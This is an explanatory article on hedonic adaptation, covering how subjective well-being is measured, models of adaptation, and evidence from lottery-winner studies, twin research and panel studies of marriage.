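# Hedonic adaptation and the design of lasting satisfaction

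## What is hedonic adaptation, and how is happiness measured?

Hedonic adaptation is the weakening over time of the effect that a lasting change in circumstances has on a person's well-being. A pay rise that delighted someone in March may feel ordinary by December, and a misfortune can become less painful in the same way. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999), a survey that later writers still use for definitions, applies the term to a paralysed person whose arms grow stronger and who handles the wheelchair better, one who takes up Scrabble in place of tennis, and someone who keeps busy at work to avoid dwelling on a trouble. The term therefore covers both getting used to circumstances and changing them, which can be hard to tell apart from outside.

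Hedonic adaptation matters most where conditions might improve a great deal. Suppose a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, could give everyone a better home, better health and more free time. Good conditions would no longer be expensive or hard to arrange, but would people be happier ten years later? If people adapt completely, they would not, although their houses would still be warm and medicine would still keep them alive. If people adapt to some things and not to others, or only partly, their lasting happiness would depend greatly on which conditions the AI improved.

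### Life satisfaction and affect

"Happier" is a loose word, so researchers use the term subjective well-being, meaning how well a person's life is going by their own report, including both their feelings and their overall judgement. The fullest official guidance on measuring it is *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), written for national statistics offices by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. It divides subjective well-being into life evaluation (the overall judgement), affect (feelings) and eudaimonia, which is roughly the sense that what one does is worthwhile.

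Life satisfaction is the usual measure of life evaluation. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives the standard question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The OECD wants a considered judgement rather than a report of mood. It advises survey designers to put the question near the start, and never straight after questions on health or household finances, because people who have just been thinking about their debts may base their answer on those debts instead of their life as a whole.

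Affect is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels from moment to moment. Few surveys can question people in the moment, so interviewers ask how much of the previous day they felt happy, worried, calm and sad, on a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 10 (all of the time). The scale measures how long a feeling lasted but not how strong it was. Someone who was mildly content all day scores 10 for happy, while someone who was ecstatic for an hour scores low. Frederick and Loewenstein noted that people may agree better on whether a feeling was good than on how good it was, which favours measuring time. But they also noted that a person with great highs and shallow lows has a better life than a person with the reverse, even if both spend the same share of the day feeling good.

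The affect questions ask about yesterday, which may also have been an unusual day. The OECD therefore considers them unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, because unusual days average out only in large samples. Life satisfaction is easier to collect, and close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting it in national household surveys by 2023, while their practice on affect still varied. This is probably one reason so much of the research on adaptation is about life satisfaction.

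The two measures can diverge because people judge their lives against some standard, while their feelings depend more on how their days go. A lawyer who makes partner may rate her life a point higher but spend her days more tired and worried than before. A person could also feel better without rating their life any higher. In *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) recalls his wife's conviction that people in California are happier than people elsewhere, although they do not report being more satisfied. She explained that Californians are used to a pleasant life and set a higher standard for it. Kahneman built a research programme on this idea but abandoned it because the data contradicted it.

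Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, argue that pleasant emotions, unpleasant emotions and life satisfaction are separable components of well-being. Someone whose life grows quieter may have both fewer joys and fewer worries, so whether that person is happier depends on which of the two is measured. A design for lasting satisfaction could therefore succeed by one measure and fail by another.

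Whether half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is a small or large difference depends on how much people's answers normally vary. Researchers measure this variation with the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each person's answer and the mean, or roughly the typical distance from the average. Suppose a country's mean life satisfaction is 7 and its standard deviation is 2. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie between 5 and 9, and a rise of one standard deviation, or 2 points, would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 84 people in 100.

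Effects that look small on the printed scale can be large when measured in standard deviations. In a country where the standard deviation is 2 points on a 10-point scale, three-quarters of a standard deviation is only 1.5 points, yet Diener and colleagues note that most psychologists would call a difference of that size large. They reason that hardly anyone scores at the ends of the scale, so a difference should be compared with how much people's scores actually vary. Standard deviations also let researchers compare surveys that use different scales. The drawback is that the size of the unit depends on the population, so where people give very similar answers, the same 1.5 points amounts to more standard deviations.

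### What can happen after a move to a better home

Suppose a woman named Ruth moves from a damp one-room flat to a dry one with three rooms and a garden. She is delighted in the first month but much less so two years later. Psychologists would say she has adapted, but the word covers at least three processes.

Ruth may have habituated. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated or constant stimulus. The dry walls pleased her when they were new, and now she does not notice them. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, a draft textbook chapter, treats this as adaptation in the narrow sense and attributes it to emotions responding more to changes than to steady states. Ruth's opinion of the flat need not have changed. She doesn't think about it while she brushes her teeth, but if a friend asks, she says it is excellent.

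Or her aspiration level, the standard against which she judges what she has, may have risen. In the old flat, Ruth would have called any dry room a good home. Now three rooms are the least she would accept, and she has seen a neighbour's better kitchen. She may enjoy the garden every morning and still rate her housing no higher than she used to, because her standard rose as her housing improved. Expectations can also raise the standard. If the landlord promises a new bathroom by spring, the old one may start to annoy her in January.

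The remaining process is contrast, in which a memorable past experience makes later ones seem worse. If Ruth's first summer in the garden was glorious, with friends over every weekend, later summers may disappoint her by comparison. Griffin and Gonzalez (2013), in *Endowment and contrast*, give the example of a spectacular meal or vacation that the next one can't match. But the memory is also a pleasure in itself, which Tversky and Griffin, in *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*, call the endowment effect. They hold that a past event's influence on present well-being is the balance of the two effects. Contrast can also make Ruth happier, for as long as she remembers the damp.

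Aspiration and contrast both involve comparison, but an aspiration level follows what a person ordinarily has, while the past peak used for contrast can stay fixed for decades. Frederick and Loewenstein mention Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in the 1917 revolution. Their memoirs suggest that they felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing everything with what they had once owned.

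The difference between a moved standard and a dulled response also affects what a person wants next. Armenta, Bao and colleagues (2014), in *Is Lasting Change Possible*, describe a man in a 400-square-foot apartment with a 450-square-foot one next door. When he moves in, the two seem much the same. Once his standard has settled at 400, the extra 50 square feet look attractive and he may try to switch. If his feelings about housing have dulled altogether, which they call desensitisation, he neither notices the difference nor cares. They reserve the term hedonic adaptation for the moved standard, while Frederick and Loewenstein apply it to both. Anyone trying to make tenants more satisfied would therefore need to know whether a claim that people "adapt to housing" means that they want something better or that they no longer care.

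For the moved standard, Frederick and Loewenstein set out a simple model that other researchers had used widely. Let $X_t$ be the quality of Ruth's home in year $t$, and let $AL_t$ be her adaptation level, the quality that feels neutral to her that year. Then

$$AL_t = a\,X_{t-1} + (1-a)\,AL_{t-1}$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. Her feeling about the home is $u_t = C + (X_t - AL_t)$, where the constant $C$ stands for any pleasure that the thing gives regardless of comparison.

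Set $C$ to zero for now. Ruth's old flat had a quality of 3 for many years, so her adaptation level is 3. The new one is a 7, and $a$ is one half. In the first year her feeling is $7 - 3 = 4$. In the second year her adaptation level rises to 5 and her feeling falls to 2. Her feeling then falls to 1 in the third year and one half in the fourth. If she had to return to the damp old flat at that point, she would feel $3 - 6.5 = -3.5$ about a place that used to leave her neutral.

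The constant $C$ allows some pleasure to remain after adaptation. Frederick and Loewenstein's example is pizza, which tastes good even when it is no better than the last one. If the garden has a $C$ of 2, Ruth's mornings there settle at 2. Much of the dispute over adaptation is about whether better homes, health and leisure have constants like this and how big they are. The model's obvious weakness, which Frederick and Loewenstein concede, is that the influence of past experience fades too smoothly. With $a$ at one half, the weight of that glorious first summer halves every year, so the model can't account for a peak that still troubles someone long afterward.

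All of this assumes that Ruth's ratings mean the same thing each time. She might instead feel as good as ever but have changed what she means by a 7, which researchers call scale shift.

### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure that an experience gives, and wanting is the urge to seek it again. They usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A heavy drug user may crave a dose that no longer brings much pleasure, while many people enjoy every walk they take but seldom feel an urge to go. Ruth might spend her evenings scrolling through property listings, which she does not enjoy, in search of a house that would please her no more than her current one.

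The distinction between wanting and liking bears on a puzzle about adaptation. If better conditions never make people happier for long, why do people go on chasing them? *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* raises this question by comparing adaptation to a treadmill, since a runner who gets nowhere could step off. One answer is that people mistakenly believe each time that the next achievement will bring lasting happiness. Another possible answer is that people can want things without liking them, which requires no mistaken belief. It also means that what people ask for or choose is imperfect evidence of what pleases them. A machine that gave everybody whatever they reached for might feed their urges while giving them little pleasure.

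### The treadmill and the set point

Writers often conflate two strong claims that have shaped the subject. The hedonic treadmill is the claim that adaptation is complete, so better conditions never raise happiness for long. It comes from a 1971 essay in which the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied to happiness an older theory of how people judge things like weight. The set point is the partly inherited level of well-being to which a person supposedly returns after good and bad events. Lykken and Tellegen (1996), in *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, gave the idea its usual form using a study of several thousand middle-aged twins. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, credit them with the term.

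The claims differ on where people end up. In the original treadmill theory, everyone drifts back to neutral, neither happy nor unhappy. Diener and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this means a sick beggar without friends is as happy as a healthy billionaire with many. A set point is specific to each person and can be well above neutral or below it, so a cheerful beggar might be happier than a gloomy billionaire, and would remain happier if they exchanged places.

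The two claims also need different evidence. The treadmill is a claim about how conditions affect people, so testing it requires seeing whether a change in conditions has a lasting effect. Twin studies can show how much of the difference between people is associated with their genes, but they don't settle what would happen if everyone's conditions improved together. For example, tall parents tend to have tall children, yet whole populations have grown taller on better food. Lykken and Tellegen could therefore be right about inheritance even if the treadmill claim is false.

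The treadmill theory predicts that ten years after people get the new homes and the free time, they will all be back at neutral. A strict set-point theory predicts that each person will be as cheerful or gloomy as before. If the set point can move, or if it is a range rather than a single level, what the machine does might shift people within it or beyond it.

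## Were lottery winners really no happier than other people?

The treadmill claim owes much of its fame to a small study published seven years after Brickman's essay with Campbell. In *Lottery winners and accident victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois State Lottery, seven of whom had won the full million. For comparison, they interviewed 22 people from the same areas and used earlier interviews with 29 people paralysed in accidents.

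Each person rated how happy they were at this stage of their life, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. They also rated their past happiness, the happiness they expected in future, and their enjoyment of everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. Winners and controls did not differ significantly on past or future happiness, but the winners enjoyed everyday things less, averaging 3.33 compared with 3.82 for the controls.

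Brickman and colleagues had predicted this from contrast and habituation. Compared with the win, ordinary pleasures such as breakfast would seem dull, and the new pleasures that the money bought would wear off. Suffering did not make paralysed people enjoy small pleasures more. They idealised their lives before the accident, which did not make them happier in the present.

In a second study, Brickman and colleagues found that their results were not explained by differences between people who buy lottery tickets and people who don't, or by interviewers mentioning the lottery. But they could not show that their 22 winners were typical of winners, and because they interviewed each of them only once, after the draw, they could not show how happy the winners had been before it. Kim and Oswald (2020), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, point out that 32% of the winners had no educational qualifications,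 against 18% of the controls, and that Brickman and colleagues did not adjust for the difference. Kim and Oswald also suspect that the study reached unusual people who were happy to be interviewed. That might be true, but the controls had to agree to an interview too, so it is unclear which group this would favour.

### What a sample of 22 can show

Failing to find a difference is not the same as finding that there is none. Brickman and colleagues did not print the standard deviation of their happiness ratings, but the economists Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, worked it out from the F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them. For two groups of equal size $n$, F is the square of

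$$t = \frac{\bar X_1 - \bar X_2}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

where $\bar X_1 - \bar X_2$ is the difference between the two averages and $s$ is the standard deviation. F was 0.27, so $t$ is about 0.52. The averages differ by 0.18 points and $n$ is 22, which makes $s$ about 1.15 points. The winners were therefore about 0.16 standard deviations happier than the controls, with a standard error of 0.30.

A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. Here that range, the 95% confidence interval, runs from -0.43 to 0.75 standard deviations, so the winners might have been somewhat less happy than their neighbours, or happier by an amount that most psychologists would call large. If winning raised happiness by half a standard deviation, a study with 22 people in each group would fail to detect the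 gain nearly two times in three.

The accident victims were significantly less happy than the controls, by 0.86 points or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, though their average was still above the middle of the scale. The winners' confidence interval includes gains up to about the size of the victims' loss, so winning the lottery could have helped people as much as paralysis hurt them. A single interview also could not show how much of the victims' unhappiness had already faded, which panel studies of disability can examine.

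Most retellings left all of this out. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* quotes Diener's influential 1984 review: "Lottery winners are no happier, and quadriplegics no less happy, than normal controls." The part about quadriplegics contradicts the study. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* asked whether a lottery can buy happiness and answered "No", citing the 22 winners.

The same chapter also criticizes the prizes as modest, which seems unfair. After Lindqvist and colleagues deducted an assumed 30% tax and converted the prizes to 2011 prices, they ranged from $123,000 to $2.46 million, with an average of $1.18 million. The study was weak because it had so few winners, not because the prizes were too small.

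### British winners and the cost of a ticket

A better study would question people before and after they won. Gardner and Oswald (2006), in *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, did this with the British Household Panel Survey, which follows the same people year after year. They measured well-being with the General Health Questionnaire, twelve questions about things like sleep, worry and confidence. Scores range from 0 to 36, and higher scores mean more strain. Healthy people typically score between 10 and 13.

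Only 137 of the observations were wins above £1,000. Half of those were below about £2,000, and the largest was about £120,000. In the year of the win, strain rose by about half a point more among these winners than among other people. A year later, it was barely lower than before the win. From two years before the win to two years after, however, the winners' strain fell by 1.22 points, while it rose by nearly 0.2 points among people with small wins or none. This is a relative improvement of about 1.4 points, or 0.26 standard deviations.

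Adaptation predicts the opposite, an early delight that fades. Gardner and Oswald suggest that a win may disrupt people's lives at first, or that people save the money and benefit only once they spend it. Other details make it harder to believe that the money alone made winners happier. People with bigger prizes did not improve detectably more than people with smaller ones, though Gardner and Oswald attribute this to the small sample. The winners' strain had also dropped in the year before they won, which they call a potential concern. If that drop was chance, some of the rise in the winning year may have been a return to normal.

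Apouey and Clark (2015), in *Winning big but feeling no better?*, used more years of the same survey and counted wins above £500 as big, giving them roughly 670 big wins. Two years after a big win, mental health and life satisfaction were both about 0.08 standard deviations higher. As in Gardner and Oswald's study, there was no significant rise after one year, but the eventual gain in mental health was less than a third of the one they found. Winners also smoked more and did more social drinking.

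Neither pair of researchers knew how much people spent on tickets, and Kim and Oswald argue that this hides some of the benefit of winning. Someone who wins $1,000 after spending $1,000 on tickets is no richer. People who buy more tickets also win more, so a comparison that ignores spending will partly compare people who have lost a lot on tickets with people who never played.

To measure spending directly, the researchers had questions about lottery tickets added to a monthly survey of Singaporeans, mostly aged 50 to 70. In the previous year, players had spent an average of S$1,687 on tickets and won an average of S$353. Among all 5,626 people in the sample, winnings had no detectable association with life satisfaction or happiness when the analysis left out spending. With spending held constant, people who had won more were significantly happier and more satisfied with their lives.

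Correcting for ticket spending is sensible, because only luck should determine which of two people who bought the same tickets wins more. But the correction relies on people remembering a year of purchases accurately, and its largest estimates are hard to believe. People who had won more than S$10,000, or about US$7,000, were two-thirds of a point happier on a six-point scale, which is more than half a standard deviation. Few people in the sample had won that much. Kim and Oswald also accept that ticket spending can't explain the 1978 result, because those winners won so much more than tickets cost.

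In data from another panel study, in Germany, Oswald and Winkelmann's *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* found that wins raised people's satisfaction with their income and their lives. Kim and Oswald, however, describe the results of another analysis of German data as rather mixed.

### Swedish winners, up to 22 years later

The strongest evidence comes from Sweden. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) covers people who had won 5 to 22 years earlier. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research, where Lindqvist works, 3,334 people answered questions in autumn 2016, and just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or about $220,000.

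The economists designed the comparison so that only luck should separate large winners from everyone else. In Kombi, a subscription lottery, they matched each large winner with four players of the same sex and year of birth who held the same number of tickets that month. This accounts for ticket spending better than asking people to remember it. In the other lottery, Triss, they compared people who had won different amounts in televised draws. About two-thirds of the people surveyed by post replied, and large winners were about as likely to reply as everyone else. The economists also committed to their main analyses in advance, so they could not pick the most flattering result afterwards.

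Large winners were more satisfied with their lives. In the 2018 version, Lindqvist and colleagues estimated the gain at 0.037 standard deviations for every $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.014. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would add 0.37 standard deviations, or about three-quarters of a point on a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. This is a moderate gain, and it contradicts the claim that people adapt to money completely.

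The gain also showed no sign of shrinking with time. It was 0.072 standard deviations per $100,000 among people who had won in 1994 to 1996, about twenty years before the survey, and 0.044 among those who had won in 2009 to 2011. Winners from 2006 to 2008 showed no gain. These estimates are too imprecise to rank.

Because the economists questioned each person only once, they inferred this persistence by comparing people who had won in different years. Their sample included nobody in the first five years after a win. Ruth's case from the last section shows why those missing years matter. With a speed of adaptation of one half, the part of her pleasure that came from comparing the new flat with the old one would have shrunk to one thirty-second of its original size after five years. Almost all the pleasure left would be the constant $C$, which doesn't depend on comparison. The Swedish gain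 looks like the same kind of constant, but for wealth. The winners may well have been much more delighted in the first month, and nobody knows how much of that delight they lost.

The result also depends heavily on a few people. When Lindqvist and colleagues left out prizes above about $580,000, the estimated gain in life satisfaction fell only slightly, to 0.029, but its standard error rose to 0.024, so the gain was no longer statistically significant. The form of the prize may matter too. People who won a lump sum gained 0.063 standard deviations of life satisfaction per $100,000, while people who won monthly payments gained 0.002, even though their satisfaction with their finances rose at least as much. But this was one of twenty subgroup comparisons. Two of the twenty looked significant, and about one would be expected to by chance alone.

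Lindqvist and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones by converting each study's estimate to the effect of winning $100,000 in 2011 prices. The earlier studies included one by Mikael Lindahl, which found fewer mental health problems among 626 Swedish winners of mostly small sums, and one by Peter Kuhn and three colleagues, which found no significant change in happiness among 223 Dutch households six months after they won.

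| Study | Average prize (2011 US$) | Measure | Effect of $100,000, in standard deviations (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brickman and colleagues | 1,180,000 | Happiness | 0.014 (0.025) |
| Lindahl | 5,566 | Mental health | 0.28 (0.12) |
| Gardner and Oswald | 8,775 | Mental health after two years | 2.95 (1.05) |
| Apouey and Clark | 5,800 | Life satisfaction after two years | 1.37 (0.42) |
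| Kuhn and colleagues | 22,506 | Happiness after six months | -0.11 (0.22) |
| Lindqvist and colleagues | Large winners: 220,000 or more | Happiness | 0.016 (0.014) |
| Lindqvist and colleagues | Large winners: 220,000 or more | Life satisfaction | 0.037 (0.014) |

Taken literally, Gardner and Oswald's estimate means that $100,000 would improve mental health by almost three standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to nearly the top. An effect that large is not credible. The conversion assumes that $100,000 does more than eleven times as much as $8,775, but the first few thousand dollars may matter most, for example by clearing a debt. Small studies of small prizes also have such large standard errors that only a huge estimate could reach significance, so those that do find an effect have probably overestimated it.

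The 1978 study that started the argument is consistent with the best one, which is Swedish. For happiness, the 1978 estimate was 0.014 per $100,000 and the Swedish estimate is 0.016. The 1978 interviews were also consistent with the Swedish gain in life satisfaction. Brickman and colleagues had too few winners to detect an effect of that size, and later writers treated the failure to detect an effect as evidence that there was none.

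### Why satisfaction rose more than happiness

The Swedish results for happiness were closer to the popular story that lottery winners are no happier than other people. The estimated gain was less than half the gain in life satisfaction and was not distinguishable from zero, and the effect on mental health was just as weak. In Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?*, the researchers note that their colleagues often use happiness and life satisfaction interchangeably.

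Lindqvist suggests to the Swedish Institute for Social Research that people's happiness ratings depend strongly on how they feel at the moment, while satisfaction is more about having what they think they can demand of life. That matches the distinction between affect and life satisfaction. But the survey's happiness question, "Taking all things together, how happy would you say that you are?", also calls for an overall judgement. Nobody asked these winners how much of the previous day they had spent feeling worried or calm, so it is not known whether the money made them feel better day to day.

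Another explanation, which needs no theory about moods, is that people probably consider their finances when they judge their whole life. Winners were clearly more satisfied with their finances, by 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000, but not detectably more satisfied with their health, friends, relatives, work or homes. Satisfaction with finances had a correlation of 0.46 with overall life satisfaction. Multiplying 0.067 by 0.46 gives 0.031, close to the observed gain of 0.037 in overall life satisfaction. A correlation is only a crude measure of how much weight people give their finances, but greater satisfaction with finances could plausibly explain the whole gain.

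The Singapore survey complicates this. Kim and Oswald asked how much of the past 30 days people had been happy, which is closer to affect, and winnings were more strongly associated with the answers than with life satisfaction. All the wins were from the previous year. Money may improve people's feelings for a while and their judgement of their lives for much longer, or one of the two results may be wrong. No one has followed the same large winners on both measures from the week of the draw.

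The Swedish economists also compared winners with people who had higher incomes, treating each prize as an income paid out over 20 years. An extra $10,000 a year from the lottery raised life satisfaction by about three-quarters of the gap between people whose incomes differed by that amount, and the shortfall could easily be due to chance. For happiness, the gain was only about a third of the gap. Higher earners may be happier partly because of good health or a cheerful temperament, which helped them earn more and which a lottery prize doesn't provide.

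### What the winners did with the money

Most of the Swedish winners still had a significant part of their money ten years later, according to Lindqvist. If they had squandered it within a year, a small effect a decade later would not be evidence about adaptation. The same three economists report in *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* that winners spent their prizes and cut back on work, but modestly and evenly over many years. They found no significant link between prize size and long-term health.

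This slow spending makes the lasting satisfaction harder to interpret. A winner who buys a boat in the third year and helps a daughter with a deposit in the ninth has had a series of improvements rather than one to get used to. She also has savings against bad luck, which she may think about whenever a bill arrives. The lottery studies can't separate the effects of the improvements and the savings, so the Swedish result may not apply to a better home that someone receives once and then lives in.

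Many Swedish winners also worked less, which the institute suggests may partly explain why they were more satisfied. The cut was small, with earnings from work falling by about $1,200 per $100,000 won in the year after a win. Satisfaction with spare time rose slightly, by 0.026 standard deviations per $100,000, just short of statistical significance. Using the British panel survey, Belloc, Molina and Velilla (2025) found in *Effects of Lottery Wins on Household Labor Supply* that women's working hours fell after a win, while men's did not change significantly. They did not study well-being, so it is unknown whether the women enjoyed the extra time.

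Winning $100,000 raised satisfaction with one's home by an estimated 0.008 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.020, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make people happier with better housing. The winners may have moved and then adapted, or raised their standards as Ruth did. They may also have stayed where they were, or already liked their homes. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

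### Winning alone

A lottery prize differs from a general improvement in living conditions because hardly anyone else gets one. A woman who wins a million dollars can buy more, but she also becomes richer than her neighbours, and Kim and Oswald note that money brings rank and status. Any satisfaction she gets from her new rank would disappear if everyone on the street became equally rich. A superintelligence that improved every home in a city would leave everyone's rank unchanged, so lottery studies may overstate what it could achieve. They may also understate it, because a prize leaves many causes of misery in place, such as illness and loneliness, and because the Swedish winners lived in a rich country where public services already covered many basic needs. Trials that give cash to very poor households are a better guide to the effect of meeting those needs.

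The Dutch lottery comes closest to enriching a neighbourhood together, since winners shared their prizes with others in the locality. Kuhn and colleagues found no gain in happiness, and ticket spending does not explain this because they could control for the number of tickets people had bought. Kim and Oswald suggest that the sharing, together with somewhat smaller prizes, might explain it. However, the households had won an average of about $22,500, and the confidence interval for the effect of winning $100,000 runs from a loss of about half a standard deviation to a gain of about a third.

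## Do people return to a set point after major life events?

Few people win a lottery, and winning mainly changes their finances. Marriage, bereavement, unemployment and disability are far more common, and they change whom people live with, how they spend their days and what they can physically do. If everyone has a set point, people should return to theirs after these events. Researchers have followed thousands of people through them, and much of the dispute over set points is about how to interpret the results.

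### The case from twins

Lykken and Tellegen inferred a set point from how alike twins are. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in well-being, genes probably explain the extra likeness, as long as both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings. The simplest calculation is

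$$h^2 = 2\,(r_I - r_F)$$

where $r_I$ is the correlation between identical twins' scores and $r_F$ the correlation between fraternal twins' scores. The result, $h^2$, is heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. If the correlations are 0.48 and 0.24, heritability is 48%. Lykken and Tellegen's own estimate was between 44% and 52%, while income, education and marital status could each account for no more than about 3%. Diener and colleagues add that identical twins who grew up in different homes were much more alike than fraternal twins who did, so a shared home can't be the whole explanation.

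Lykken and Tellegen's most famous figure, 80%, applies only to the lasting part of well-being. They questioned smaller groups of twins again after four and a half years and after ten. If, for example, people's scores ten years apart correlate at 0.5, about half of the differences between people last. If one identical twin's score today also correlates at 0.4 with the other twin's score ten years later, it predicts that score four-fifths as well as the other twin's own score today does. Genes would then account for about 80% of the lasting half, or 40% of all the differences between people. Luhmann and Intelisano report that later studies found an average heritability of 30% to 40%, with higher estimates for long-term well-being and estimates between zero and 35% for how people feel at a given moment.

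Lykken and Tellegen suggested that "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller". This doesn't follow from their figures, because heritability is a ratio:

$$h^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_G + V_E}$$

$V_G$ is the variation in well-being that comes from genes, and $V_E$ is the variation from everything else. If both are 1.2, heritability is 50%. Now suppose a government gives everyone similar housing, schooling and medical care, and $V_E$ falls to 0.3. Heritability rises to 80%, although nobody's genes have changed and a bad home still lowers well-being as much as before. Heritability would also not reflect a gain that everyone shared, as with the populations that grew taller on better food.

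Genes can also affect happiness through circumstances. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 1989 theory by Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing that outgoing people experience more good events and anxious people more bad ones. If a woman's sociable temperament helps her find a husband and the marriage makes her happier, the gain will count as genetic in a twin study, even though she would not have had it without the marriage.

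The 3% figure is just as easy to misread, because an event that badly hurts a few people explains little of the variation across the whole population. Suppose 5% of a population is unemployed and one point less satisfied with life than everyone else, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.55. Unemployment would then explain only 2% of the variation in life satisfaction, even though each unemployed person would be about two-thirds of a standard deviation less satisfied.

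Husbands and wives seldom share more genes than strangers do. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* describes research on more than 800 couples over 20 years, in which spouses' well-being tended to rise and fall together. They were most alike in their satisfaction with things they shared, such as income and housing, and less alike in satisfaction with health and leisure. People may choose partners with similar temperaments, but this would not explain why the couple's satisfaction changes in the same direction.

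### How much well-being changes over the years

If people had fixed set points and only short-lived ups and downs, their life satisfaction scores would correlate about as well over eight years as over two. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, the correlation was 0.51 after two years and 0.37 after eight. Luhmann and Intelisano report that such correlations eventually level off at about 0.30, compared with about 0.60 for personality. Well-being is therefore partly stable over the long term, but much less so than personality.

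Affect is less stable overall than life satisfaction. In a meta-analysis that Luhmann and Intelisano cite, stable influences accounted for 42% of the variation in affect and 52% in life satisfaction. Hudson, Lucas and Donnellan (2017), in *Day-To-Day Affect is Surprisingly Stable*, questioned Germans up to three times over two years and found that lasting traits accounted for between a third and a half of the variation in daily affect. In an Australian panel that Diener and colleagues analysed, unpleasant emotions were about as stable over eight years as over two, while the correlation for pleasant emotions fell from 0.37 to 0.23. A set point may therefore describe unpleasant emotions better than pleasant ones.

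Averages over several years are a better test than single answers because a bad week affects them less. Using 17 years of the German panel, Frank Fujita and Ed Diener compared each person's average in the first five years with their average in the last five. Most people stayed close to where they began, but 24% changed significantly, and 9% changed by about two standard deviations or more. That 9% is hard to reconcile with a strict set-point theory, although the comparison does not show what had happened to them.

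### Following people before and after an event

To learn how an event affects people, researchers find people in a panel study who experienced it and compare their answers from before and after. Simply comparing married and single people in one year is unreliable because happier people may be more likely to marry. Following the same people removes much of this selection effect, since each person serves as their own comparison.

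Anticipation is harder to deal with. Suppose a man's wife dies in 2000 after a year of illness. He was already miserable in 1999, so a researcher who treats that year as his normal level of happiness may conclude that he had fully recovered by 2003, when he was only as happy as he had been while his wife was dying. Researchers therefore use earlier years as the baseline, but fewer people have been in the study long enough to be included.

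Satisfaction can also drift with age whether or not anything happens, so researchers can match people who experienced an event with similar people who did not. Annual interviews are also imprecise about timing, because someone widowed last week and someone widowed eleven months ago may both appear in the same year's data. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) found that recording the timing of events to within three months, rather than a year, gave a clearer picture of adaptation, especially after bad events.

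Without this kind of design, a study can appear to show a fast recovery that did not happen. In 1996, Eunkook Suh, Diener and Fujita found that only events from the previous three months predicted people's well-being, and concluded that the effects of most events fade within that time. Luhmann and Intelisano object that the study did not track how each person's well-being changed after an event, so it could not show that anyone had returned to a baseline. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* adds that the participants were university students, and that recovering from a bad grade is different from recovering from a divorce.

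### Marriage and the choice of baseline

Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, used 15 years of the German panel to follow 1,761 people who married and stayed married. Two or more years before the wedding, these people were already 0.28 points more satisfied than average on a scale from 0 to 10, which suggests that more satisfied people are more likely to marry and stay married. From the year before the wedding to the year after it, they were a further 0.23 points more satisfied. From the second year of marriage onwards, they were an estimated 0.006 points below their own baseline (standard error 0.038), so this comparison rules out an average lasting gain of more than about 0.07 points.

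Zimmermann and Easterlin (2006), in *Happily Ever After?*, thought the baseline was wrong. Many Germans live together before they marry, so the "before" years might already include some of the benefit of having a partner. Among people who later married, 67% were living with a partner in the year before the wedding, as were 29% of those observed earlier than that. Using 21 years of the same panel, Zimmermann and Easterlin counted only years when people had no live-in partner as the baseline. Satisfaction rose 0.18 points when people began living together, reached 0.37 points above the baseline around the wedding, and then settled at 0.17 above it.

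Cohabitation probably explains only part of the disagreement. If 29% of the baseline years included a gain of 0.18 points, the average baseline would rise by about 0.05 points, but the two estimates of the lasting gain differ by about 0.18. Richard Easterlin had already raised the same objection in 2005. Lucas and Clark (2005) responded with *Do People Really Adapt to Marriage?*, which accounted for cohabitation using 19 years of data on 2,230 people and still found no lasting boost. Zimmermann and Easterlin had also adjusted for age, income, employment and number of children, and those adjustments may account for most of the remaining gap.

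Age could greatly affect whether people appear to return to a set point. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a later study in which people also returned to their earlier level of satisfaction after marrying. But similar people who stayed unmarried became less satisfied over the same years, so the married people were probably better off than if they hadn't married. Someone who is as satisfied at 38 as at 28, while most people become less satisfied over those years, has gained from marriage, even though comparing them only with their own past would show complete adaptation.

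Lucas and Clark also point out that the share of Americans who were married fell from 72% in 1972 to 45% in 2000, while average happiness hardly changed. This is weak evidence, since many other things changed over those years. They make the same objection to Easterlin's 2003 argument that young Americans became happier at the ages when they were marrying.

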